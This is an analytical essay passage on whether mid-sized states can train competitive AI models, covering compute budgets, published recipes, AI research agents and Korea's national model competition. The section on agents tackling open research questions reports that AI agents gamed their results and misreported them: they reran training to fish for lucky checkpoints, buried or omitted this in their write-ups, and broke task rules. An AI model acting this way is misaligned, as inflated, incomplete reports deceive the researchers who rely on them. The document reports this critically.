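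### Frontier budgets and national ones

OpenAI's computing budget is larger than any of the public programmes discussed so far.

| Programme | Planned or proposed spending |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing in 2026 | about $50 billion in one year |
| EU AI gigafactories | €20 billion in total |
| EU AI factories | about €10 billion in total |
| US National AI Research Resource (proposal) | $2.25 billion |
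| Britain's Edinburgh supercomputer | £750 million |
| OpenEuroLLM | €37.4 million over three years |

If the gigafactories' equipment lasts five years, their cost comes to €4 billion a year, less than a tenth of OpenAI's budget. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's figure includes the cost of serving its users, while the European figure leaves out most running costs. The public money will also be spread over several sites and many users. South Korea is buying chips for its developers too. The main exception is the United Arab Emirates. It may import 500,000 chips a year, which would cost $15 billion at the price assumed earlier, though much of that hardware will presumably serve foreign customers.

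The gap in chips is as wide. Epoch AI used the electric power of OpenAI's data centres to estimate that the company has about 1.7 million chips, presumably counted as H100 equivalents, which is about 70 times as many as Germany's Jupiter has. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele give a lower figure, 1.4 million, for the whole United States at the start of 2026. Very fast growth could explain the discrepancy, but the two estimates probably also differ in what they count.

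Europe's public hardware compares better when the measure is a single pretraining run. If one team had all of Jupiter for 90 days and matched the utilisation of the Apertus run, it could perform about 5.7 × 10²⁵ operations. That is 1.5 times what Meta used for the largest Llama 3 and almost six times what DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro. Epoch's assumptions about GPT-4.5 imply between 0.9 and 4.3 × 10²⁶ operations at 30% utilisation, so the European team would reach between 13% and 61% of what OpenAI used for one model in 2024. But the team would have no time left on the machine for experiments, and every other Jupiter user would have to wait three months.

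The size of a lab's largest training run is an imperfect guide to whether it leads. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI describes this as an exception to OpenAI's pattern of using roughly 100 times as much with each full generation. Total computing capacity may be a better measure because it also covers experiments and reinforcement learning. By the earlier calculation, a lab with a seventieth of OpenAI's capacity and an equally good recipe would be about 20 months behind. But it would have trouble keeping its recipe that good, because it couldn't run the experiments that OpenAI can.

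### The cost of testing an idea and of scaling it

A government with a limited budget might spend modest sums to find out which research directions work, and seek billions only when it has one worth scaling. This works well for some parts of the training recipe. A data experiment can cost $80, and DeepSeek first tested its mixture-of-experts design in a model with 2 billion parameters. A small team can also show investors that it knows how to train a model before anyone buys it a large cluster.

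At the frontier, however, testing costs more than the final run. In 2024, OpenAI spent over nine times as much on other R&D computing as on its final runs. Improvements that appear only at large scale need large tests, and an idea that works in a cheap test on a small model may not work in one 1,000 times larger. What counts as a modest sum therefore depends on the kind of model the government wants.

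Public machines are already big enough to train a competent model from scratch. If a project like Apertus used as much compute for tests and repairs, relative to its main run, as Hugging Face did, it would need about 9.5 million chip-hours. That is $28 million at $3 per chip-hour, or less than 17 days of Jupiter at full capacity. If such a project can get that much machine time, experienced engineers and better data would help it more than additional chips would. The CSET survey is most relevant to projects like this, although few of its respondents had trained anything so large.

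A strong open-weight model costs roughly ten times as much. Z.ai spent $216 million on R&D computing in a year, and MiniMax spent $141 million. Renting 20,000 chips, Liang's figure for DeepSeek, would cost $350 million a year at $2 per chip-hour. Many mid-sized countries could afford this if they gave the chips to one or two teams, but they would need the team as much as the money. The cost will also rise, since the Chinese companies' figures are already more than a year old.

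Compute is the binding constraint on training a frontier model for any developer that already has a good team. Liang's statements and OpenAI's spending on experiments are the best evidence for this. Gundlach and colleagues' results add some support, but they come from very small models. Europe's gigafactory budget would cover less than half the cost of OpenAI's computing for 2026, even if one lab received all of it.

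## Whether published recipes and AI agents can replace experience

A country that lacks experienced model trainers may be able to get some of their knowledge without hiring them. Several developers now publish almost everything they used to build a model. AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and work on a task for hours or days, also do much of the engineering at the leading labs. If published material and agents could replace a core team, a small state with enough chips could train a competent model with ordinary engineers.

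### What developers publish and what they keep

The Allen Institute is among the most open developers. For Olmo 3, it released the final weights, training text, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints. The teams behind Apertus and K2 Horizon have released much the same material.

The chip maker Nvidia has partly joined them. In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), it promised to release the weights, training software and recipes for a family of models, along with all the data it had the right to redistribute. The largest, Nemotron 3 Ultra, followed in June 2026. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, and Nvidia pretrained it on 20 trillion tokens. According to Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the release includes the model before and after post-training, a grader model, practice environments and several new datasets, one of them with 173 billion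 tokens of code.

| Model | What anyone can download | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Weights, checkpoints from during training, data, code, logs | Mainly what the team knows but never wrote down |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Weights, recipe, much of the data, practice environments | Specialist teacher models, data for very long texts, text that Nvidia may not redistribute |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Weights and a detailed technical report | Training data and most of the training code |
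| GPT-5.6 | No part of the model | Nearly everything |

The gaps in Nvidia's release are mostly in post-training. Nvidia trained more than ten specialist versions of the model, in fields such as coding, search and safety, and then taught the main model to imitate them in two rounds, but it did not release the specialists. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra Training Recipe* acknowledges that nobody can reconstruct the whole chain from public material, and offers a simplified single round to show how the steps work. It also leaves out the stage that taught the model to handle texts of a million tokens, because the data for that stage is not public.

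Closed labs publish far less. OpenAI describes the training data for GPT-5.6 as a mixture of public internet material, information from partners, and material from users, human trainers and researchers. A competitor learns almost nothing from this. The leading American labs do not disclose their models' sizes, their data mixtures or the ideas that failed in their ablations. The list of failed ideas may be the most valuable of these to a lab with little compute to waste.

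### The price of following a recipe

Emad Mostaque, founder of the image-generation company Stability AI, argued in June 2026 that releases like Nvidia's make pretraining feasible on modest budgets. A rough estimate supports this claim. By the usual rule of thumb, pretraining Nemotron 3 Ultra took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations, almost the same as Apertus. At 40% utilisation, the 768-chip cluster in the earlier example could do this in 110 days, using about 2 million chip-hours. That would cost $6 million at $3 per chip-hour.

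A real project would cost more because it would also need tests and repairs. If the final run took 63% of the computing budget, as it did for SmolLM3, the total would be about $10 million. If it took 12%, as it did at Z.ai, the total would be about $50 million. Either sum is modest for a state, although neither includes post-training on the scale that leading developers now use.

Nvidia has good commercial reasons to make training look easy. *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) argues that Nvidia is heading towards having only two real customers, Anthropic and OpenAI, or about seven counting the big cloud companies, most of which are designing their own chips. Every government that trains a model is another buyer, and free recipes raise demand for chips much as Google's free browser raised demand for web search. Nvidia's motive does not make the recipes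 worse, since anyone can test them, but it is a reason to give less weight to the company's enthusiasm for national models.

The recipe also suits Nvidia's newest hardware. Nvidia did most of the pretraining in a 4-bit number format, which its Blackwell chips can process at up to four times their 16-bit speed. When engineers switched copies of the model back to 16 bits at three points in the run, the loss differed from the 4-bit run's by less than 0.4% on average. Publishing the method is valuable because the Swiss team could not get even 8-bit training to work reliably. But the older chips in the Swiss machine and in Germany's Jupiter have no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, so two of Europe's best public supercomputers would gain no speed from it.

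Nvidia seems likely to continue these releases for a while. On December 1, 2026, it announced the Nemotron 4 family, with the first model due in early 2027.

### Nvidia's trouble with its own recipe

The training of Nemotron 3 Ultra diverged twice, even though Nvidia had used nearly the same recipe on a smaller model, Nemotron 3 Super, and few organizations had comparable equipment or staff.

The run first failed at about 8 trillion tokens. To speed up communication between chips, engineers had started summing the corrections to the model's output layer in 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. The model also has two auxiliary parts that learn to predict tokens further ahead, and the recipe gives each part's corrections only a twentieth of the normal weight. The 16-bit format keeps two or three significant digits, so adding a correction to a sum several hundred times larger leaves the sum unchanged.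 As a result, the auxiliary parts' corrections were almost entirely lost. Engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint, restored the 32-bit sums and continued.

Training diverged again at about 16 trillion tokens, and Nvidia never found out why. Switching to 16-bit arithmetic throughout did not help, so the 4-bit format was probably not the cause. Before the divergence, the load on the busiest expert in the first expert layer had risen from about 5 times the average to about 12 times, and signals in the early layers had begun to grow abnormally at 7.5 trillion tokens. The engineers returned to the checkpoint at 15 trillion tokens and started lowering the learning rate early, which kept the run stable. They settled for 20 trillion tokens in total.

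Anyone who reads Nvidia's account can avoid the mistake with the output layer. The account is less useful on the later divergence because it gives a remedy but no cause. A team training a model of a different size cannot tell from it whether the same problem will return, or how early to act. Nvidia's engineers could not predict the divergence either when they scaled up from Super.

### The laser builders

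The sociologist Harry Collins studied this problem in laser research. *The TEA Set* (1974) follows British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had built first. Although journals had described the design, Collins found nobody who had built a working laser from written sources alone. Every group that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who had already made one work.

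Secrecy and competition explain part of this, but some of the knowledge was tacit: people had gained it by practice and could not fully write it down. Often the builders did not know which details mattered. Collins later described a wire in these lasers that had to be short. Early builders did not realise its length was important, so they had no reason to mention it.

Training a model on a new cluster depends on many details that published recipes leave out. No recipe could have warned the Swiss team about the problem with its chip driver, because that problem was specific to its machine. The team also borrowed settings from OLMo 2, but they did not suit its different design.

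The comparison fails in one important respect, because an engineer can copy a training program exactly and run it, whereas laser builders had to make or buy every part and no two lasers were identical. The engineer can also check the result far more often. The builder of a laser that did not work had few clues to the cause. A team that follows Olmo 3 can compare its loss with the published logs throughout the run and find roughly where the two diverged, which provides some of the help it would otherwise need from an experienced colleague.

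An exact copy of Olmo 3 would have no value as a product, because the original is free to download. A national project is worthwhile only if it changes something, such as the model's languages, size or design, and each change makes the published logs a less reliable guide. The recipe is therefore most useful for practice. A new team could spend its first months reproducing part of a published run on its own cluster, where any difference from the logs would come from a mistake by the team or a fault in the cluster.

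The Mistral, MBZUAI and Swiss cases do not contradict Collins, since all three had experienced people on the team or on call. However, nobody seems to have tried the obvious experiment of giving capable beginners a cluster and every published document but no contact with anyone who has done this kind of training before.

### Agents inside a leading lab

Agents might fill in some of what published recipes omit, since they can read every recipe and then try things on the actual machine. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic also estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August under human supervision, up from under 1% in February.

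These figures come from a lab full of experienced researchers, who decide what the agents should do and notice when a result looks wrong, so the figures do not show what agents would achieve without such people. Volume of code is also a poor measure of progress. Anthropic reported earlier in the year that contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, then calculated that coding agents had made individual researchers more than twice as productive, which is a large gain but possibly much less than eightfold.

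### Agents that speed up pretraining

The best evidence on pretraining comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Contestants improve the model's design, the low-level chip code and the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the model to reduce its errors). METR (2026) notes that the Muon optimizer, which came out of the contest, was later used in the large models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. By April 2026, AI agents had set four of the recent records.

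Prime Intellect, an American company that rents out chips and trains open models, then had agents work on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. They could change only the optimizer, the schedules, the starting weights and a few other settings. The company's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two agents ran about 10,000 experiments in two weeks in May. The better one, Claude Opus 4.7, needed 2,930 steps, against 2,990 for the human baseline. That is only 2% fewer, but people had already worked hard on the problem.

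Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports a larger test of 18 models in 153 runs, with each run using eight Nvidia H200 chips. The table shows the best result for each of five of these models, taken from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

| Model running the agent | Steps after one day | Best result (steps) | Share of gap closed | Time to best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
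| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 days |

The percentages imply a scale from 3,290 steps down to 2,600. Fable 5 therefore cut the number of steps by 17%, a compute multiplier of about 1.2 if each step uses the same amount of compute. It ran for 8.7 days on eight chips, or about 1,700 chip-hours, which would cost about $5,000 at $3 per chip-hour, excluding fees for the model. A national lab would willingly pay that for about 20% more effective compute.

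But these are the best of several attempts on a tiny model, and DeepSeek's experience with Hyper-Connections shows that a change that improves a small model can make a large one unstable. Testing agents on bigger models takes a lot of compute. OpenRSI, a benchmark that academic and company researchers are still building, has a sample pretraining task that would take 18,432 H100-hours per attempt, or 128 chips for six days. Its models have between 550 million and 2.5 billion parameters, still far fewer than a model in a full-size run.

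### Agents on open questions

Agents do much worse when a task requires a new idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested this using Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent post-training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 had never seen the paper on it. Each got 3,000 chip-hours and no internet access to invent a method that would beat a strong older one. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human-invented method's gain, but only 15% after adjusting for slower training and for score improvements that broke the task's rules. Epoch AI put Fable 5 at 2%, effectively no improvement.

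Both agents also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually make a useless method look good, and their notes show they understood this. Fable 5 described its repeat runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its repeat runs at all.

Newer models, which had probably been trained on the paper, did better but still fell short of the original result, and so did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the full text. The agents had a written description of the method, working software and thousands of dollars' worth of compute, but they still could not fully reproduce the gain. Collins's laser builders had similar trouble working from published descriptions.

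Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents even more freedom. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, $3,000 in model fees and additional money for chips. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers then reviewed the agent's papers. The agent did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers scored its papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

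Most of its mistakes were errors of judgement. It gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours, tested ideas on small or artificial datasets, and spent less than half of its budget even though neither paper met its own standard. When automated reviewers criticised a study's design, it added caveats instead of changing the design. GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes when the researchers repeated one of the experiments. Two papers are a small sample, and reviewers may prefer their own approach to a question, but these rejections do not seem to have been close.

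Fable 5 closed more than 80% of the gap in the speedrun but almost none in Owen and Bye's test. The most likely reason is that a speedrun experiment is short and uses little compute, so the agent can try thousands of changes and keep whatever works. In Prime Intellect's May test, the average experiment took 1.4 chip-hours. Much of the work before a large run can be tested in the same way, including data filtering, tuning chip code and many ablations. The large run itself is a single experiment, and whoever is in charge may have to decide after a trillion tokens whether to start again. No public test shows that an agent can make such a decision well.

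Agents' tendency to exaggerate would hurt beginners most. An experienced researcher may notice that an agent has picked a lucky checkpoint, but a team that relies on agents because it has no experienced researchers is likely to believe the write-up. Newer models than these are already available, and they have improved quickly. Still, Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models, including these two new ones, on its own staff's work in November, and that none met its standard for an employee.

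### If expert labour becomes cheap

If agents do overcome these weaknesses, expertise would cost much less. A government would need a few good people to direct the agents instead of two or three dozen, and a country like Latvia could assemble such a group. This would help most with training a competent model from scratch, because that target stays roughly fixed while reaching it gets cheaper.

Progress would then depend more on compute, though how much more depends on whether labour can replace experiments. As a rough model, let

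R = Lᵃ × K¹⁻ᵃ

where R is research progress, L is skilled labour, K is compute for experiments, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much labour matters. If a is 0.5, nine times as much labour triples the lab's progress with the same chips. If a is 0.2, the same increase in labour raises progress by only 55%. Nobody knows the true value, and it probably differs between tasks. In either case, each further addition of labour helps less than the one before, and chips become the better purchase.

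The 30-person national lab from an earlier section had 2,200 chips, about as many per person as DeepSeek. If agents let each person do the work of nine, the lab would have as much labour as DeepSeek's 270 researchers and engineers, but only about 8 chips for each researcher's worth of work. It would need about 20,000 chips, worth $600 million, to match DeepSeek's ratio. Agents also use up computing time quickly. The two agents in Prime Intellect's May test kept about 42 chips busy around the clock. At that rate, a "fast lane" allocation on Europe's public supercomputers would supply one agent for about three months.

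Cheap labour from AI agents would not help a newcomer catch up at the frontier and, if anything, would widen the gap. The leading labs would have the same labour, and have it first, because they can use their strongest models before releasing them. They also have far more chips for the agents' experiments.

### Agents that others can switch off

A lab that replaces scarce engineers with rented AI agents depends on access that governments and companies can restrict. The US order of June 2026 barred foreigners from Fable 5, the model that later did best in Prime Intellect's test. On June 26, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to selected partners at first, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026). Kan and colleagues think it plausible that OpenAI and Anthropic will eventually stop selling access to their most capable models. A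 national lab that used Claude or GPT to build its own model might also run into trouble with the terms that forbid training a rival model on their answers.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tested how quickly people could make a fine-tuning program run faster with help from either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to get as far as the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This small pilot covered only one task, but it suggests that a team forced back to an older model could lose nearly half its productivity on such work.

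Downloaded open-weight models offer some protection here too, and Kimi K3 did almost as well as Claude Opus 5 in the speedrun. Nvidia used Chinese open models, including Alibaba's Qwen and one from MiniMax, to prepare some of Nemotron's training data. But licences are becoming stricter. Kan and colleagues note that a company earning more than $20 million a year from hosting models must negotiate separately with Moonshot before offering Kimi K3.

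A government that plans to rely on agents could reduce the risk from losing access to them by rehearsing its training work with a downloaded model on its own chips, and by keeping enough engineers to finish a run without any agent. A lab whose staff had only supervised rented agents would struggle to finish a run if access ended halfway through pretraining, because the cluster would keep failing every few hours and the staff would need to know how to restart it.

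## Korea's national model competition as a test

South Korea has probably come closer than any other country to testing what national labs lack. Since 2025, its science ministry has offered several developers chips, data and money for hiring, given them all the same task and scored their models. The target was a Korean language model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading ones, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026).

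### What the state gave each team

The ministry launched the competition in June 2025. Fifteen consortia applied, and in August the ministry chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI (owned by a games company) and the start-up Upstage. It planned to drop one team about every six months until two remained, and to support those two through 2027.

| Input | First-round support | Who got it |
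|---|---|---|
| Chips | About 3,000 H100 equivalents in total | LG, NC AI and Upstage |
| Data that each team chose | 2.8 billion won ($2 million) per team | All five |
| Shared data | 10 billion won, plus 20 billion for broadcast video | All five |
| Recruitment from abroad | About $1.4 million per team | Only Upstage accepted it |

The teams started from unequal positions. Inven Global's *Naver Cloud, UpStage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research* reports that the ministry rented its chips from SK Telecom and Naver, so it gave those two companies none in 2025. The data funding in the table totals 44 billion won, or about $33 million, while Kan and colleagues put it at $45 million. They say most of it went to Korean companies for books, news articles and video, and they estimate the programme's total budget at about $350 million.

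Four of the five teams turned down free money for hiring, even though Pleias and others consider talent the scarcest input. It is unclear why. The teams may already have had enough good people. They may also have thought the money too little to attract anyone worth hiring, since $1.4 million is less than a tenth of what large companies reportedly offered some of DeepSeek's main researchers.

### Naver Cloud's borrowed encoder

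On January 15, 2026, the ministry removed two teams instead of one. NC AI had missed the minimum benchmark score. Naver Cloud had passed the benchmarks, but its model used a vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen. A vision encoder is a separate neural network that turns images into numbers for a language model to process. Kan and colleagues say Naver had also borrowed an audio encoder.

The ministry's guidance had required teams to do everything from design to pretraining themselves and ruled out models fine-tuned from foreign ones. Digital Today reports that the ministry accepted the use of open-source material as normal, but required developers of independent models to initialise the weights and then train them. A team could therefore copy a foreign architecture but not foreign parameters, even in an auxiliary part. Naver replied that it had developed its own encoders and could swap them in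 at any time. According to Kan and colleagues, the rules had been unclear on this point, and the ministry settled it only after the teams had submitted their models.

Korean academics disagreed too. Seong-yeop Lee of Korea University thought the decision was predictable because the state wanted AI for core infrastructure and could not accept the risk of technological dependence. Kyung-jeon Lee of Kyung Hee University argued that what matters is the right and ability to modify and run a model independently, regardless of who trained its parts.

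Kyung-jeon Lee's argument seems right about security of supply, because Alibaba cannot switch off an encoder that Naver has downloaded. The ministry's rule makes more sense as a test of skill, because a team that borrows a trained part has not shown that it can make one. The team would need that ability if Alibaba stopped publishing its encoders.

The rule allowed plenty of other borrowing. *'독파모' 4강 승부처는 '효율'…모델별 전략 뜯어보니* (정, 2026) describes how LG later built its second-round model by "upcycling", which means enlarging an existing model and reusing its weights. The ministry allowed this because the weights were LG's own. The rule also did not stop teams from training on text that foreign models had written or selected.

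The ministry then held an extra round to fill the empty place. Naver Cloud and NC AI declined to enter, as did Kakao, a large internet company that had failed to qualify in 2025. Motif Technologies, a start-up that had also failed to qualify that year, won the place.

### How 14 people trained Motif 3

Motif split off from Moreh, a Korean maker of AI infrastructure software, in February 2025. That June it released its first pretrained model, with just 2.6 billion parameters. Its chief executive said in a November 2026 interview that Motif had 31 employees (서, 2026, *엔비디아가 선택한 국산 AI 모티프…"내년 1분기부터 수익 창출"*). Fourteen of them worked directly on models, the same number as during the competition.

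Motif built Motif 3 in about five months on 768 Nvidia B200 chips, according to *모티프, 엔비디아 투자 받는다…글로벌 AI '톱5' 도전* (이, 2026). Kan and colleagues estimate that all the computing, including experiments, cost about $15 million. The company had raised $17 million from investors.

*Motif 3* (2026), the company's technical report, describes a mixture-of-experts model with 314 billion parameters, 13.2 billion of them active, trained on 12.5 trillion tokens. Training took about 9.9 × 10²³ operations by the usual rule of thumb, roughly what DeepSeek used for V2 and a seventh of what the Swiss team used for Apertus. At an assumed 30% utilisation, 768 B200s could do it in 22 days. Pretraining would have used about 15% of the available chip time, leaving most of the five months for experiments, post-training and mistakes. Five months on 768 chips is about 2.8 million chip-hours, so Kan and colleagues'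 figure of $15 million implies more than $5 per chip-hour. Either they assumed a high rent or they included earlier experiments.

Much of Motif's recipe came from other developers. It used DeepSeek's way of connecting layers, its method of predicting extra tokens and some of its low-level chip code. Motif trained with the Muon optimizer and did its reinforcement learning with Nvidia's software. Its main invention was a form of attention that combines DeepSeek's memory-saving version with a second calculation that estimates irrelevant signals and subtracts them. In an ablation with models of about 10 billion parameters, it needed 9.2% fewer tokens than DeepSeek's version to reach the same loss, a compute multiplier of about 1.1.

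About 70% of Motif's training text came from Nvidia's public Nemotron collection, and Motif collected and processed most of the rest itself. Less than 15% came from other sources, including any data the Korean state had bought. Nvidia had used Chinese open models to prepare some of the Nemotron data, so Motif's model probably learned in part from Chinese models even though it met the ministry's rule on foreign weights.

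Motif did make its model process Korean more efficiently. It trained its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and let a single token cover a common phrase of several words. On a sample of Korean Wikipedia, each token covered 5.31 bytes of text, compared with 4.03 for Qwen3.5 and 3.34 for DeepSeek-V4. The model therefore needs 37% fewer tokens than DeepSeek's for the same Korean text. English text also takes fewer tokens, and Motif estimates that its 12.5 trillion tokens hold as much text as 15 trillion of a competitor's.

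The borrowed methods did not work unchanged. Motif's engineers had to make at least three repairs:

- *Layer connections.* DeepSeek's design can multiply a layer's output by up to two before passing it on. Over Motif 3's 53 layers, this produced more and more extreme values. The team gradually lowered the limit to one during the run.
- *Attention limits.* A method from Moonshot shrinks two sets of parameters, called queries and keys, when attention scores grow too large, and divides the correction equally between them. In Motif 3, five sets of queries share each set of keys, and the equal split shrank the keys towards zero. The team cut the keys' share to about 31%.
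- *Routing.* In some early layers, the mechanism that assigns tokens to experts occasionally collapsed and overloaded a few of them. The engineers replaced its parameters with a copy from a healthy neighbouring layer, and the collapses stopped.

A similar overload had preceded Nemotron 3 Ultra's unexplained second divergence. Motif's team caught its collapses early because it constantly measured how many tokens each expert received and how much each contributed to the result. Published methods saved the 14-person team years of research, but the team still had to recognise when a method was failing and work out what to change.

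### Four models and their scores

The four remaining teams published their models in July 2026, and the ministry announced the results on August 18. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that the state provided about 768 B200 chips in the first half of the year, apparently to each team. SK Telecom rents out chips, so it certainly had more, and LG presumably did too. The index scores below come from *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026).

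| Team | Organisation | State-supplied chips | Model | Size | Artificial Analysis index | August decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | Start-up, 14 people on models | 768 B200 | Motif 3 | 314 billion parameters | 47 | Eliminated |
| Upstage | Start-up with state money for hiring abroad | about 768 B200 | Solar Open2 | Less than half of LG's or SK Telecom's | 37 | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | Telecoms company in a conglomerate | about 768 B200 | A.X K2 | More than twice Motif's | 35 | Advanced |
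| LG AI Research | Research arm of a conglomerate | about 768 B200 | K-EXAONE 2.0 | More than twice Motif's | 31 | Advanced |

Motif had the highest index score by ten points and the lowest total in the competition. The ministry later published the average and the best score for each part of the evaluation, which 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*, sets out:

| Test | Maximum points | Average | Best score |
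|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 25 | 9.48 | 11.9 (Motif) |
| Korean state agency's benchmarks | 15 | 13.05 | 13.4 (SK Telecom) |
| Ten outside experts | 35 | 28.75 | 29.5 (LG) |
| 49 heads of AI start-ups | 15 | 10.53 | 11.6 (SK Telecom) |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | 7.03 | 7.6 (LG) |

The ministry seems to have converted index scores proportionally, so that 100 on the index would earn all 25 points. No model comes near 100, and Motif's 16-point lead over LG on the index shrank to about four points after the conversion. The gap between the best and worst teams was 2.4 points in the expert review and five in the user tests. Kan and colleagues say Motif came last in both.

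The user tests hurt the last-place team more than the expert review did, although critics have mostly attacked the expert review. No team can have scored more than 19.2 out of 25 with users, because that is the sum of the two best scores. The last-place team was five points behind the top team, so it scored at most 14.2, while the average was about 17.6.

### The case for and against eliminating Motif

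Motif filed an objection in late August, asking for the detailed scores, the experts' reasoning and an explanation of why a large lead on an international index had counted for so little. It did not ask to be reinstated. It also asked whether the users had known which company's model they were testing. Kan and colleagues say the users had known, which would favour well-known companies like LG and SK Telecom. The experts could award up to 15 of their 35 points for a project's expected impact and contribution, a category in which a conglomerate with millions of customers has an advantage.

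Kan and colleagues also heard that the experts feared foreign investors might take Motif's technology abroad. This fear seems odd to Kan and colleagues because the competition required teams to publish their technology. It makes more sense if the experts were worried about losing the 14 people, since publishing a model's weights does not keep its engineers in the country.

The ministry answered that it had never meant to judge the competition on benchmarks alone. It had agreed on the scoring weights with the participating companies and announced them in advance. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung praised Motif's technical ability but said the company had scored lower on usability and applicability. SK Telecom had already deployed its models on a large scale, and Upstage was working with the internet portal Daum and the Korean chip maker FuriosaAI.

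Motif's chief executive later gave the ministry's view some support, saying in November that a lack of time and resources had kept the company from doing enough reinforcement learning and other post-training, and that the next model should offer complete usability. That fits a model that solves hard test problems but is less pleasant to use. But the telecoms company KT sells access to Motif 3, so at least one large Korean firm considers it good enough for customers.

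The ministry probably followed its own rules but chose a poor way to find the team best able to train a model. A blind test would have cost almost nothing extra. Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon came close to conceding that the selection method was poor when he questioned whether a system designed a year and a half earlier was still valid. But the ministry rejected Motif's objection on September 11.

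Nvidia judged Motif more favourably. Its venture arm contacted Motif in July, after seeing a preview of Motif 3 and before the ministry's decision. On November 9, Motif announced that Nvidia would join its next funding round, but the amount and the size of the stake are not public. Kan and colleagues had warned that elimination might force Motif to leave Korea to find money and chips, but in November its chief executive was still working in Seoul.

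Nvidia's investment does not show who was right. The company wants more developers to train open models on its chips, and Motif had trained mostly on Nvidia's data. Nvidia was investing in a promising team, while the ministry also wanted a model that Korean firms would use.

Motif plans to publish its next model, Motif 4, in the first quarter of 2027 and hopes to reach the world's top five. It also intends to drop the licence that lets KT sell Motif 3 without paying for it.

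### What four teams can show

The teams' index scores ranked in almost the reverse of the order that money and size would predict, which is the strongest evidence that know-how mattered. The teams apparently had access to similar numbers of state chips. LG and SK Telecom had much richer parents and larger models, yet they finished 16 and 12 points behind a company with 14 model developers.

The ministry did not assign teams at random, however, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Motif inherited people and software from Moreh, whose business was making large clusters of AI chips work efficiently, and its developers had trained two smaller families of models before Motif 3. The team therefore resembles Mistral's experienced founders more than a group of talented beginners. A government should not expect the same result from giving 768 chips to 14 bright graduates without that experience.

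The companies also had different goals. SK Telecom needs a model that can serve its customers in Korean, and LG's model won praise for reliability and risk management. Motif needed to impress investors, and a high rank on an international index is a good way to do that.

Developers can train for such tests. Motif trained seven specialist versions of its model, then combined them into one. Their specialties included working in a computer terminal, writing office documents, reading long texts and admitting ignorance, all of which are covered by the benchmarks Motif reported. These abilities are also useful outside the tests, so the overlap does not show that Motif gamed the index. Its precautions included excluding programming tasks that overlapped with a well-known test and discarding solutions that the model had copied from elsewhere.

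Its scores on individual tests are uneven:

| Test | Motif 3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal tasks | 74.9 | 64.0 |
| Real software repairs | 76.2 | 77.4 |
| Scientific programming | 40.6 | 50.0 |
| Research-level physics | 6.6 | 12.9 |
| Factual recall | 30.1 | 42.9 |

Motif 3 does best on practical tasks where a program can check the result, which is roughly what you would expect from a small model with well-chosen post-training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has five times as many parameters, used about ten times as much pretraining compute and knows many more facts. A single composite score doesn't show this difference between practical skill and factual knowledge, which may partly explain why ordinary users liked Motif 3 less than you would expect from its index score.

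Even so, a score of 47 was clearly below the frontier. Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world in August and fourth among open-weight models, though it beat the best American open models of the time, including Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Its score should not be compared with the later scores of 26 for Mistral Large 4 and 31 for K2 Horizon, which probably come from a harder version of the index.

Kan and colleagues conclude that training an open model that nearly matches the leading ones takes fewer resources than most people think, and that every major state could afford the $15 million. The first claim seems right, but the $15 million leaves out what Nvidia spent preparing the data and what DeepSeek and Moonshot spent finding the methods. Motif got both the data and the methods for free. If those companies stopped publishing, the next model of this kind would cost far more.

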